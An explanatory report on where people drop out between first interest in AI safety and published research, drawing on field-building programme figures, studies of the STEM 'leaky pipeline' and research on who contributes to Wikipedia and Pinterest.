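# The leaky talent pipeline into AI safety research: where people drop out between first interest and published work

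## The route from first interest to a published paper

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, either because a system pursues something its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. Some of the work is technical, such as trying to find out what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), testing models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), and designing safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators (AI control). The rest, usually called AI governance, concerns laws, company policies and agreements between states.

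AI safety researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, smaller research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities. Companies and governments pay their own staff, but much of the remaining work depends on philanthropy. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) thinks that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, likely supplies well over half of the philanthropic money.

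The sources support only a rough estimate of the field's size, from one thousand to a few thousand people, and only some of them publish research. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide published around spring 2026 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. A September 2025 tally of organisations' staff came to about 1,100 full-time posts, roughly 600 of them technical. This was probably an undercount, because it left out academics and others who do safety work at places that do not call themselves AI safety organisations. In November 2026 BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on the subject, wrote of "only a few thousand people" working to make AI go well, a looser description that may not cover the same jobs. For the companies alone, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI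 Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Żurek looked for a reliable headcount for 2026 and found none.

### The stages

Field-building is work meant to increase the number or quality of people in a field, through means such as courses, fellowships and student groups. Field-builders tend to picture the way in as a pipeline, a fixed series of stages with some people leaving at each. Older research on science careers uses the same model. Someone who ends up publishing usually goes through the following stages.

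1. Hearing of the subject, through a video, a book, a news story, a friend or a university group.
2. Reading about it regularly, on blogs, in newsletters, or on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum).
3. Taking a course.
4. Finishing a small project, for instance repeating a published experiment and writing up the result.
5. Entering a research programme: a selective scheme, often under the name of fellowship or camp, in which newcomers do a research project under a mentor.
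6. Publishing a first piece of authored research, meaning original work under the person's own name.
7. Continuing to publish, which usually takes a job, a doctoral place or a grant.

Peer-reviewed papers, preprints (manuscripts posted online without waiting for review) and forum posts each count as authored research in at least some statistics. A forum post can take an afternoon and a conference paper most of a year, so a figure for "people who publish" means little unless we know which kinds of work it includes.

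Five programmes recur along the route. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people take in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. ARENA (2026), the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week technical bootcamp in London for about 30 people that ends with a one-week project. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week. AI Safety Camp (2025) puts people into online teams that each spend three months on a project chosen in advance. MATS (2026) is a funded, full-time fellowship of 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, with mentors from AI companies and independent research groups.

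These programmes do not exactly match the numbered stages. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are research programmes, but for many participants they also serve as the small project that comes before a more selective programme. SPAR requires no prior research experience, and its organisers report that many successful applicants had none. By contrast, Labenz notes in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, that MATS applicants effectively need some tangible research output to get in. ARENA lists MATS among the places its graduates have gone. One person can therefore pass through three programmes, and adding up the programmes' alumni figures would count that person three times.

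The end of the route is also unclear. According to its *Summer 2026* programme description, MATS lets fellows who show strong research potential apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded work. A fellow on an extension may well be publishing, and may even be working on a second paper, without yet having a permanent job.

Not everyone follows this route. *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline*, an early diagram by Aman Patel and a co-author, arranged organisations from left to right by stage, with the height of each bar showing the number of participants. A commenter objected that it left out universities, writing that most AI safety researchers do their first research with a professor on another subject, then go on to a research master's degree or a PhD. The commenter gave no figures, but the co-author accepted the point and added a note on academic programmes. A person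 who skips the earlier stages and joins partway along is a late entrant. Late entrants matter for any count because they appear among the published authors without having taken the courses.

### What field-builders mean by a leak

Field-builders call the pipeline "leaky". One of them used the word in the opening lines of a 2026 EA Forum post about the whole route, which lists suspected leaks stage by stage and suggests remedies for most of them. The author wrote it during the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for people who want to organise, manage and recruit in AI safety. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the first cohort's projects.

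The overview follows people from discovering AI safety, through starting to care about it and building skills, to choosing a job. Its suspected leaks include people who watch a video about AI risk and never learn where to read more, newcomers whom the forums' technical language puts off, applicants who give up after a rejection, and fellows who move from one fellowship to the next without taking a job. The overview is useful as a description of the route, but it is weak evidence of how many people drop out and where. The author acknowledges that many of the leaks might not be much of a problem, and that while people in the field broadly agree on some, others are "less-evidenced speculation" from acquaintances who had completed or run programmes. The route also ends in employment of any kind, including operations and communications, so someone who never publishes can still count as a success.

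The word "leak" covers three different events.

A person quits. They stop reading, abandon a course halfway, or decide that the subject is not for them.

Some people want to continue, but a programme or employer rejects them. Whether this happens depends as much on the number of places as on the applicant. When places, mentors or jobs are limited, the share of applicants who get through falls as more people apply. If 300 people apply for ARENA's 30 or so places, about 10 per cent get in. If 600 apply, the share falls to about 5 per cent, even though the same number of people enter the course.

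Field-builders disagree about whether the field is short of jobs or short of skilled applicants. One reader replied under the overview that organisations with 300 to 500 applicants for a post can take the best candidate and pass over many who are similarly capable, some of whom later leave because they need a job. 80,000 Hours agrees that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants but holds that only a small fraction typically have what employers want, with a large gap between the best candidate and the next. Settling the question would take some measure of how good the rejected applicants were, as well as how many there were.

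Some people leave the research path for other useful work, such as running a fellowship after finishing one, and so still contribute to AI safety. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), Kairos and Constellation, the two organisations behind the Generator Residency, argue that competent generalists (programme managers, founders, chiefs of staff) are among the field's scarcest people, and that ambitious juniors drift into research because its fellowships are easier to find and to put on a CV. They were advertising a programme for generalists at the time, so they had a stake in the argument. However, 80,000 Hours also says it knows many people who left promising research or policy careers and, in its judgement, did more good as field-builders.

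People disagree about what counts as "useful". The overview treats a fellow's choice of a job at an AI company over one at a research organisation as a possible loss, although some of the companies' staff publish safety research. The three events can also be hard to tell apart. An applicant rejected by two programmes may stop trying, and a survey a year later will record that person as having quit.

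### How to measure the loss

The basic measure is the conversion rate, the share of people at one stage who reach the next. If 1,000 people read regularly about AI safety and 200 of them take a course, the conversion rate is 20 per cent. The other 800 count as attrition, whatever their reason for not taking one.

A course's conversion rate depends on which group of participants it is calculated from. If 200 people enrol, 120 finish, and 12 of those who finish later enter a research programme, the rate is 10 per cent of those who finished and 6 per cent of those who enrolled.

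Published success rates for BlueDot Impact vary with who is included and which outcomes are counted. 80,000 Hours writes that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them, or about 14 per cent, now have full-time AI safety roles. BlueDot advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. That figure covers only graduates rather than everyone reached, and it counts "impactful" roles rather than full-time AI safety roles, at an organisation that also teaches biosecurity. These differences may explain why the six-month rate is higher than the one covering several years. Neither figure counts authored research, so neither gives the conversion rate from a course to a publication.

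Outcomes are also undercounted in recent groups, because their members have had less time to reach them. This problem is called right-censoring. If one in five people from every course published a preprint, always in the third year afterwards, then in December 2026 there would be 20 authors among 100 people who took the course in 2022 and none among 100 who took it in 2025.

Pooling the two groups gives 10 per cent, half the true rate. The error is worst for fast-growing programmes, because most of their alumni are recent. Fast growth is common in this field. SPAR, for example, called its spring 2026 round, with more than 130 projects, its largest yet. Using a fixed window, such as BlueDot's six months, makes old and new cohorts comparable. But six months suits job offers better than papers, because it is seldom long enough to learn a field, do original work in it and publish the results.

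Another problem is selection on the outcome. A study of only published authors cannot show what separates them from people who never published. Suppose 40 of 50 published authors (80 per cent) once took an introductory course. If 4,000 of 5,000 people who never published (also 80 per cent) took it, having taken the course does not help predict who will publish.

Some of the field's most quoted evidence comes only from people who stayed. 80,000 Hours cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people already working in AI safety. Over 60 per cent named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This is decent evidence that such projects are part of the histories of people who stayed. It cannot show what share of the people who encountered the same projects went on to do anything, because the survey did not include those who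 drifted away. 80,000 Hours concedes, in discussing whether bad first impressions drive people off, that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

Even an accurate conversion rate doesn't measure how many people are counterfactual researchers, meaning those who became researchers because of a programme and would not have done so without it. 80,000 Hours roughly calculates that if BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in the field only about 10 per cent more likely to join it, the courses would account for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and measuring it would require data on what similar people did without taking the course.

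## What studies of science careers found about drop-out

Education researchers and US officials described science careers as a pipeline decades before AI safety field-builders borrowed the idea. *Beyond the Leaky Pipeline* (Wu and Uttal, 2020) traces the metaphor to a 1986 report by the National Research Council. *Bye Bye Ms. American Sci* (Speer, 2021) credits the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the university research in the US, with making it popular. Most of the work that followed concerns STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), often with national samples of tens of thousands of people. It is useful here because it shows how easily a pipeline chart can exaggerate a loss, and because it offers some evidence on whether to recruit people earlier, keep more of those already there, or make it easier to join late.

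### The forecast of 675,000 missing graduates

In 1984, at the White House's request, policy analysts at the National Science Foundation (NSF) began comparing the supply of scientists and engineers with the demand for them, according to *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony to Congress from Congress's auditing office. They published their main study, *The Science and Engineering Pipeline*, in April 1987. A second paper from the same division, *The Pipeline for Scientific and Technical Personnel*, traces the stages from the 4 million Americans who were in tenth grade (aged about 15 or 16) in 1977 to the doctorates the analysts expected them to earn.

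| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In tenth grade, 1977 | 4,000,000 | |
| Interested in a career in natural science or engineering | 730,000 | 18% |
| Still interested in the last year of school | 590,000 | 81% |
| Entering college and intending to study these fields | 340,000 | 58% |
| Bachelor's degree in these fields | 206,000 | 61% |
| Graduate study in these fields | 61,000 | 30% |
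| Master's degree | 46,000 | 75% |
| PhD | about 10,000 | 22% |

This table does not follow a single group of people through every stage. The figures for interest came from surveys of about one person in 350, and the figures for bachelor's degrees came from national records. The surveys were too small to measure how many people went on to a PhD, so the analysts used a rule of thumb that 5 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in these fields do. They also assumed that everyone took eight years between the two degrees. They knew this was wrong, but the true rate would not have been available until many years later, too late for policymakers. AI safety programmes with mostly recent alumni face the same problem, known as right-censoring, because they cannot yet observe what those alumni will go on to do.

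*The Pipeline* (American Scientist, 2004) recalls that charts of the science pipeline were "ubiquitous" by 1990. They ran from 4 million students down to 9,700 doctorates, or 0.24 per cent. The percentage is so small mainly because the chart starts with every teenager in the country, 82 per cent of whom had no interest in such a career. The NSF analysts themselves noted that if the other 18 per cent all persisted, they would produce far more scientists and engineers than the country needed. A chart of AI safety that began with everyone who had watched a video about AI risk would have the same flaw.

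*Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) describes the separate calculation behind the forecast of a shortage. Peter House, the head of the policy division, started from the college-age population, which had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall through most of the 1990s. He assumed that the share taking degrees in science and engineering would stay at its historical level of 4 to 5 per cent. He set future demand at the record number of graduates in 1984–86. Each year's shortfall was the difference between that record and the projected number of graduates, and by 2006 the total reached 675,000. Over 20 years this comes to about 34,000 a year, roughly a sixth of the bachelor's degrees in the table.

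House had assumed that the country would need as many graduates as it had produced in its best years, and had not estimated how many scientists employers would want to hire. The period also varied between papers, with end dates between 2000 and 2010. Wells gives the 1987 study's figure as 692,000 for 1985–2010.

Few people who repeated the number mentioned any of this. Congress cited the number in a 1990 law as a reason to spend more on science education, and House and a colleague later wrote that the argument had helped justify President Reagan's proposal to double the NSF's budget. But *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reported that expert witnesses at a congressional hearing in April 1992 said the shortage "has never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers. House replied that he had meant to depict a hypothetical situation,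 never to forecast supply and demand. Wells's office had contacted the nine people the NSF named as the study's reviewers. Eight said they had given no formal comments, and the ninth could not remember.

A committee of the National Research Council later advised the NSF to stop producing official forecasts. It also warned against "gap" models, which compare projected supply with projected demand but leave out how students and employers respond to each other. The NSF's own figures show how large that response can be. In 1970 and 1971, more than 12 per cent of science and engineering graduates went on to a PhD. As the growth of universities slowed, the rate fell to 6 per cent by 1977 and 5 per cent by 1981. The analysts attributed the earlier peak to generous student funding and to demand for people with doctorates from growing universities and the space programme. They thought the Vietnam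 War had also made graduate school more attractive to men.

Teitelbaum, a programme director at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation writing around 2002, argued that anyone worried about the supply of scientists should ask how scientific careers compare with the alternatives. He noted that bioscientists needed 10 to 12 years after a bachelor's degree to reach an independent position, and that one study estimated their lifetime earnings at about $1 million less than those of doctors. On this view, improving the jobs open to trained scientists may increase the supply more than improving early teaching would.

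AI safety field-builders face the same difficulty. They cannot conclude that the field is short of authors just because many people drop out between a first course and a first paper. If there are few jobs, a more effective course may mainly produce more applicants for each one.

### Counting the people who join

The pipeline charts left out students who joined or returned later, although the NSF's analysts had counted them. About 250,000 students entered four-year colleges in 1980 intending to study natural science or engineering. By their third year only 110,000 were still in these fields, a loss of 56 per cent. Some 60,000 had switched to another subject, and 80,000 had dropped out or moved to a two-year college. But 55,000 students had switched in from other subjects, and another 55,000 had come from two-year colleges or returned after a break. These arrivals left the fields only about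 13 per cent smaller than at the start.

The same thing happened between the third year and graduation. About 38 per cent of the third-year students failed to finish a degree in these fields on time, but newcomers and returners replaced most of them, so the total fell by only 5 per cent, from 218,000 to 206,000. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, proposed a different picture, with a "permeable membrane" through which students, most of them undecided about their careers, could pass both ways.

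In *Problematizing the STEM Pipeline Metaphor*, Cannady, Greenwald and Harris (2014) tested how well the pipeline describes the careers of people who became scientists or engineers. They reviewed earlier research and analysed the National Educational Longitudinal Study of 1988, a national survey that followed pupils from eighth grade onwards. Nearly half of the scientists and engineers had not followed the path that the metaphor implies. Miller and Wai (2015), in *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women*, quote the 2014 paper's finding that 39 per cent of people with a STEM bachelor's degree had not intended to enter STEM when surveyed at school.

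This supports making late entry easier, and Cannady and colleagues argue that policies built on the pipeline do little to enlarge the workforce. However, the 39 per cent was calculated only among people who obtained a degree, so it does not measure how likely an uninterested pupil is to obtain one. Combining it with the NSF's counts gives a rough estimate, although the two sources cover different cohorts and define the fields differently. If 39 per cent of the 206,000 graduates had come from the 3.27 million tenth-graders with no interest in science, about 2.5 per cent of those pupils would have taken a degree in it, compared with about 17 per cent of the interested pupils. Late entrants can therefore make up a large share of a field even when very few of the people who could join late do so, and a recruiter who wants more of them has to find those who are likely to join.

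The most recent large study, *Reconceptualizing college STEM pathways* (Salzman, Douglas and Khudododov, 2026), counted both the students who left STEM and those who joined it. It used nationally representative surveys that followed students who entered four-year colleges in 2004 and 2012. About a third of those who began by intending to study STEM graduated in another subject. But in both cohorts, more students graduated in STEM than had started out intending to study it. Just under 20 per cent of the STEM graduates had begun in other subjects.

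These figures can be consistent if the 20 per cent leaves out students who began without declaring a subject. If 100 students intend to study STEM and a third leave, about 67 remain. For the graduating class to exceed 100, at least 34 other students must join, and they would make up about a third of the class. The article's abstract applies the 20 per cent only to students who began in non-STEM subjects, so undeclared students could account for the rest. However, *New Research Finds College STEM Pathways Are a Two-Way Street* (2026), an announcement from Salzman's research centre at Rutgers University, the Heldrich Center, includes undeclared students in the 20 per cent, which does not fit this arithmetic.

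The study also covers only people who completed a bachelor's degree within six years. It leaves out students who intended to study STEM but left college altogether, so the true loss must be more than a third. The American Scientist essay cites a National Science Board report in which fewer than half of the students who intended to major in science and engineering completed such a degree within five years. The shorter time limit explains some of the difference, and the different treatment of college drop-outs probably explains much of the rest.

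Even so, Salzman and colleagues conclude from the size of the class that colleges should try to attract students into STEM after they arrive, as well as retain those who intended to study it from the start. AI safety may not have a comparable supply of late entrants, because a university has thousands of students in neighbouring departments who can switch by filling in a form.

### Gaps between groups and losses overall

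Most later pipeline studies compare how fast different groups leave, usually women against men. This comparison is useful for judging fairness, but it doesn't measure how many people leave overall. The gap between groups can be small even when total drop-out is high.

Miller and Wai studied whether women in the United States were more likely than men to drop out between a bachelor's degree and a PhD. Following new graduates forward would have taken decades, so they worked backwards from two national surveys from 2010, one of 77,188 college graduates and one of 31,462 people with doctorates, in which participants reported which degrees they had earned and when. For each cohort of US citizens who took a first degree between 1971 and 2000, they divided the estimated number who had earned a PhD in the same field by the estimated number with the bachelor's degree.

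In physical science, engineering, mathematics and computing, women who graduated in the 1970s and 1980s were 0.6 to 0.7 times as likely as men to earn a PhD. Among 1990s graduates, the difference had almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. The table gives rates calculated from Miller and Wai's counts, and the last column combines both sexes.

| Year of bachelor's degree | Women with a PhD | Men with a PhD | Both |
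|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 1976–80 | 3.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| 1981–85 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1986–90 | 2.7% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 1991–95 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1996–2000 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, the gap between men's and women's conversion rates closed mostly because the men's rate fell. The pattern varied by field, and in physical science the women's rate rose. Over the same period the overall conversion rate dropped by more than a quarter, from 4.8 to 3.5 per cent. Whether the leak shrank or grew therefore depends on whether it is measured by the gap between men and women or by the share of people who went on to a PhD.

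Part of the fall is due to right-censoring, because some graduates who would later earn doctorates had not yet finished when they were surveyed. Some of the 1996–2000 graduates had had only ten years to finish, and about a quarter of the people who earned PhDs in these fields between 2000 and 2010 had taken longer than that. The problem is smaller for the 1991–95 graduates, since only 11 per cent of those PhD earners had taken more than 15 years. Adjusting the 1991–95 rate for this gives about 3.9 per cent, still well below 4.8. Miller and Wai also compared cohorts at the same number of years after graduation, and the gap between men and women closed in that comparison too.

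Comparing groups also hides any cause that affects both equally. If a shortage of academic jobs drives out half the men and half the women, the comparison shows no gap. Closing a gap may also raise the total only slightly. If women in the 1971–75 cohort had earned PhDs at the men's rate, there would have been about 1,460 more doctorates, 6 per cent above the actual total of roughly 25,600, and more than nine in ten of the graduates would still not have had one.

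Speer divided the route from high school to a mid-career STEM job into six stages and calculated how much each contributed to the gap between men and women. The choice of a first college subject accounted for 57 per cent of the gap, the move from college into work for 44 per cent, leaving STEM during college for 16 per cent, and preparation at school for 8 per cent. Women's higher college attendance reduced the gap by 14 per cent, which is why the other figures can add up to more than 100. Because the figures are shares of the gap, a stage at which most people leave would contribute nothing if men and women left at the same rate.

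Miller and Wai agree with Speer that retaining more women during the degree would do little to raise women's representation. Miller and Wai cite an estimate that equal retention of women and men in college would raise women's share of bachelor's degrees in the physical sciences, engineering and computing from 25 to only 27 per cent. They favour reaching women earlier and drawing in more students from other subjects. Speer's results also support recruiting women when students choose a subject, as well as retaining them when graduates take their first job.

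These studies don't show which stages of the route into AI safety lose the most people. Studies of why women leave science faster than men would be most relevant to similar comparisons between groups, such as whether newcomers far from Berkeley and London give up sooner than those who live there. To find out why newcomers in general stop, researchers would have to compare people who stay with people who leave, whatever group they belong to.

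### What counts as leaving

A conversion rate also depends on how researchers define the field. In *Beyond the "STEM Pipeline"*, Skrentny and Lewis (2021) measured how much this matters, using the 2003, 2010, 2013 and 2015 rounds of a national survey of US college graduates. They counted how many employed people whose first degree was in STEM were still in the field under two definitions. The first was based on job title, using the NSF's list of STEM occupations. The second was based on whether respondents said their job required the technical expertise of a bachelor's degree in engineering, computer science, mathematics or the natural sciences.

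About 60 per cent of STEM graduates had left STEM when measured by job title, but only about 30 per cent had left when measured by expertise. The difference comes from the third of graduates who had a non-STEM title but said they used their technical training, among them doctors, managers and science teachers. The choice of measure mattered in every field. In 2015, 47 per cent of engineering graduates had left by job title and 14 per cent by expertise. Among life-science graduates the figures were 81 and 44 per cent.

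The second measure relies on people's own judgement of what their work requires, which some may overstate. It also misses some real departures, because Skrentny and Lewis left out unemployed people. But a list of job titles is not a neutral standard, because new kinds of technical work appear faster than officials can classify them.

About a quarter of the graduates had left on both measures, and the evidence on retention is stronger for them. Skrentny and Lewis compared STEM graduates in jobs that did not need their STEM expertise with graduates of other subjects in such jobs, allowing for age, sex, employer and other differences. The STEM graduates earned no more in three of the four years, and in all four they were less satisfied with their work, especially with how intellectually challenging it was. Some of them might have welcomed a way back. A return in mid-career may be realistic,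 since more than half of STEM workers had taken training to improve their skills in the previous year, even among those 30 years past their last degree.

The study supports aiming retention efforts at a smaller group than the usual figures suggest, and making it easier for people who leave to return. It also shows why an AI safety programme should define what counts as staying in the field before it measures drop-out. A former fellow who now uses technical knowledge to write policy is still in the field under a broad definition, but would be missed by a count based on authored research.

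### Research experience and mentoring

AI safety research programmes depend on the idea that a supervised project makes people more likely to continue. The nearest equivalent in science education is undergraduate research, and there is some evidence in its favour. In a national study of women of colour taking STEM degrees in the United States, Espinosa found that those who persisted had more often taken part in undergraduate research programmes. They had also discussed course material with other students more often and joined more STEM student organisations.

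Students choose whether to apply for research places, and supervisors choose among the applicants. Both choices favour people who were already likely to stay. Espinosa's result therefore makes it plausible that research experience improves retention, but it does not show how many students stayed because they had a research place.

Drawing lots among suitable applicants would separate the effect of getting a place from the qualities of the people who get one. Small programmes would still struggle to measure that effect. Suppose a lottery gives 100 of 200 applicants a place, and two years later 60 of those with a place and 50 of those without are still doing research. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about minus 4 to plus 24. A programme with 30 places, such as ARENA, would need to pool several rounds to get a useful estimate.

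The benefit of a good experience at one stage may also be lost at the next. The American Scientist essay describes a scheme, which its author helped to run, that placed high-school and community-college students in working laboratories. When the organisers followed up the interns, they heard that introductory university courses were intimidating and had little to do with the problems the interns had worked on. Teachers reported that some of their most promising science students were switching to other subjects. This is one organiser's recollection, without a comparison group, but it suggests that evaluators of early programmes should find out what graduates encounter afterwards.

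Miller and Wai describe a field experiment in which academics in STEM departments ignored emails from prospective graduate students more often when the sender appeared to be a woman. Such an experiment can show that the sender's apparent sex caused the difference in replies. But it did not measure who finished a PhD, and in Miller and Wai's data, women who graduated in the 1990s went on to finish one at about the same rate as men. Women may have overcome the obstacle by writing to more people, or it may have been too small to affect the final numbers. Evidence that newcomers struggle to find a mentor therefore does not show that finding them one would reduce drop-out.

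### The case for keeping the metaphor

Critics also object to how the pipeline metaphor describes people who leave. Miller and Wai quote women who had left academic science and resented being described as leaks, one of whom complained that people were "calling me a 'drip'". Many researchers now prefer to speak of pathways, with several ways in and out, but Skrentny and Lewis point out that a pathway still treats moving forward as normal and leaving as a problem. In *STEM education in England*, Banerjee and Graham (2023) ask only that people use the pipeline metaphor with caution, since it can be ambiguous.

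Defenders of the pipeline metaphor accept that it simplifies. The NSF's analysts thought it useful for planning as long as the conversion rates were stable, and some were. For about 30 years, between 3.7 and 4.3 per cent of 22-year-olds took degrees in the traditional natural sciences and engineering, despite much switching by individual students. The forecast still failed, because the analysts made wrong assumptions about demand. Speer knows the criticisms but keeps the metaphor because it lets him compare stages. A study of college alone could easily have missed his finding that much of the gap opens after graduation.

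The later stages also matter for a practical reason: a graduate who leaves science takes years of training with them, so retaining one may be worth more than recruiting one beginner. *Plugging the Leaks in the Scientific Workforce*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that universities had become better at keeping students while paying little attention to what happened to them at work. In NSF surveys from the 1980s, about 8.6 per cent of men and 17.4 per cent of women had left science occupations.

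Miller went further than most critics when he wrote in Inside Higher Ed that the metaphor was "wrong for nearly all postsecondary pathways in science and engineering". *Has the leaky pipeline really been fixed?*, a reply on the campaign blog Finding Ada, objected that the research paper's claims were more cautious. The paper examined the step from bachelor's degree to PhD, and its closing discussion said the metaphor may suit academic careers after the PhD. Few people can enter those careers by another route. A student can switch from history to physics in the first year of college, but someone with a doctorate in the humanities has almost no chance of a permanent post in physics without a second doctorate.

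How well the model fits a stage therefore depends on how easily outsiders can join at that stage. Introductory AI safety courses and SPAR take beginners, so people lost early may be easy to replace. People lost after reaching the standard MATS expects are harder to replace, unless enough experienced researchers arrive from other fields.

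## From reading to contributing online

The first two stages of the route into AI safety happen largely online, where a person can read for years without posting. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, also depend on some readers becoming contributors. Researchers have measured where people drop out on both sites, and their results suggest what to look for on AI safety forums.

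### Four steps to editing Wikipedia

In *The Pipeline of Online Participation Inequalities* (2018), the communication researchers Aaron Shaw and Eszter Hargittai divided the path to editing Wikipedia into four steps: hearing of the site, visiting it, learning that anyone can edit it, and editing it. They asked roughly 1,500 US adults which steps they had taken. *Why people don't contribute to Wikipedia*, a research round-up by Redi, Page and colleagues in the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reports that 83 per cent had visited the site, but only 68 per cent knew that they could edit it, and fewer still had done so.

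If both figures are shares of the whole sample, about 15 per cent of the adults, or nearly one in five of those who had visited Wikipedia, had used it without knowing that they could edit it. A friendlier welcome for new editors could not have helped these people. Shaw and Hargittai concluded that changing the culture among existing editors, which had received a lot of attention, would not close the gaps in participation.

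Younger people, people with more education and people with better internet skills were more likely to reach every step. Gender mattered only at the later steps, where women were less likely than men to know that they could edit Wikipedia or to have edited it. Shaw (2018) therefore suggested, in a proposal for a conference talk titled *The pipeline of online participation inequalities*, that campaigns to recruit women should also publicize that the site can be edited.

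Income and race followed the opposite pattern, helping to predict who reached the early steps but not who became an editor. This is a little odd, because a group that loses more people early should also end up with fewer editors, unless its remaining members are unusually keen. The sample may instead have contained too few editors to reveal the difference.

In *Mind the Skills Gap*, Hargittai and Shaw (2015) had already looked at how gender and internet skill combine. They surveyed first-year students at a diverse public university in 2009 and got usable replies from 547 of them again in 2012. They counted any Wikipedia edit, even correcting a mistake or adding a picture. Men with strong internet skills were the most likely to have edited, while there was no gender gap among people with weak skills. Skill may not be the cause, however, because people who are keen on the internet probably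 both learn more about it and edit more, and a few may have picked up their skills by editing.

The two researchers chose the students without regard to whether they used Wikipedia, and gave them paper questionnaires because an online form would have put off people who spend little time online. Most earlier studies had recruited people who already edited, or had advertised on Wikipedia, so they could not show why others never started. An opt-in survey from 2008 estimated that women made up less than 13 per cent of editors, and a later correction for who had chosen to answer raised the estimate to 16 per cent.

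Surveys that recruit people online can greatly exaggerate how many take part in online communities. Shaw and Hargittai (2021, *International Journal of Communication*) asked a national sample of US adults and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the same questions. In the national sample, 12 per cent used the discussion site Reddit, compared with 73 per cent of the workers. A survey advertised on an AI safety forum would probably exaggerate participation in the same way, because regulars are the most likely to see it and answer.

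Field-builders seldom discuss the third Wikipedia step, learning that you can contribute, but AI safety has a close equivalent. Someone may follow the subject for years, assuming that only professionals write about it, and never learn that SPAR accepts people with no research experience. Field-builders could use a short survey of, say, computer science students to find out how common this is, as long as the sample included people who had never posted anything.

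### Pinterest and the reasons for stopping

In *Participation inequalities on Pinterest*, Fuchs (2024) applied the model to a site where people save, or "pin", pictures and ideas, using a survey of 1,512 US adults from the summer of 2016. The last column of the table is calculated from Fuchs's percentages.

| Step | Share of all adults surveyed | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Pinterest | 88.6% | |
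| Had visited it | 63.8% | 72% |
| Had or used to have an account | 48.8% | 76% |
| Had pinned something already on the site | 30.6% | 63% |
| Had pinned something from elsewhere on the web | 21.7% | 71% |

No single step accounts for most of the loss. Between 63 and 76 per cent of people got through each step, and about a quarter of those who had heard of the site reached the end. The conversion rates are approximate because people need not take the last two steps in order. For example, someone could pin a page from the web without ever saving another user's pin.

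Women were far more likely than men to use Pinterest (63.5 per cent against 25 per cent), and the gap was wider for contributing than for having heard of the site. After adjusting for age, education, internet skills and other traits, women had about 4.6 times men's odds of having heard of Pinterest and about 8.4 times their odds of having pinned something from the web. On Wikipedia the gap is reversed. These figures give little support to the idea that women are generally more reluctant to contribute online, and suggest that a site's subject and reputation matter a great deal. Internet skill was linked to participation at every step on both sites.

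A survey like this shows where people stop but not why, so Fuchs interviewed ten Pinterest users in Switzerland. All ten had accounts and seven of them pinned things, but only one had ever added something from another website. One of the three who never pinned said she did not really know how the site worked. Another looked up recipes when he had ingredients to use up and felt no need to save the recipes afterwards. Two mostly relied on other platforms. Several people were also annoyed that so much of the material was in English, with American measurements.

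The conversations lasted only seven to sixteen minutes, and six of the ten people came from Fuchs's own circle, so they can't show how common each reason is. But they show that someone using the model can mistake a satisfied user for a lost one. The man looking for recipes got what he wanted and left. Many readers of AI safety forums may also want only to follow the news or form an opinion, and a field-builder who counts them all as dropouts will overestimate how many could be persuaded to do research.

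### How well the 90-9-1 rule holds

The best-known rule of thumb about online participation is 90-9-1, which the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised in 2006. Of every 100 users, 90 only read, 9 contribute occasionally and 1 makes most of the contributions.

Participation in Wikipedia is far more unequal when measured over a single month. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (Redi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020) reports roughly 500,000 editors a month and visits from more than 1.5 billion devices, or about one editor for every 3,000 devices. Many readers use more than one device, but even at three devices each there would be only one editor for every 1,000 readers. The share of readers who have ever edited must be higher than the share who edit in a given month, so the ratio depends heavily on the period measured.

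For easier activities, the rule instead underestimates participation. Nearly a third of the adults in Fuchs's survey had pinned something. In Shaw and Hargittai's 2021 study, 35 per cent of the national sample had signed a petition on a petition website, 13 per cent had given to a crowdfunding campaign and 2 per cent had contributed to an online science project. Participation falls as activities become more demanding, so no fixed ratio could describe all of them.

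The rule more reliably describes how unevenly contributors share the work. About 2.4 per cent of Wikipedia's registered users have made 80 per cent of the edits. The top 15 of the 388 contributors to an early version of the Apache web server made over 83 per cent of the changes. *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (2016) examined the complete editing histories of all 863 projects run by Wikipedia's parent foundation and found that large inequalities between editors eventually became established. Its simulation reproduced the projects' growth from a few assumptions, including that editors lose motivation over time and grow attached to their own articles.

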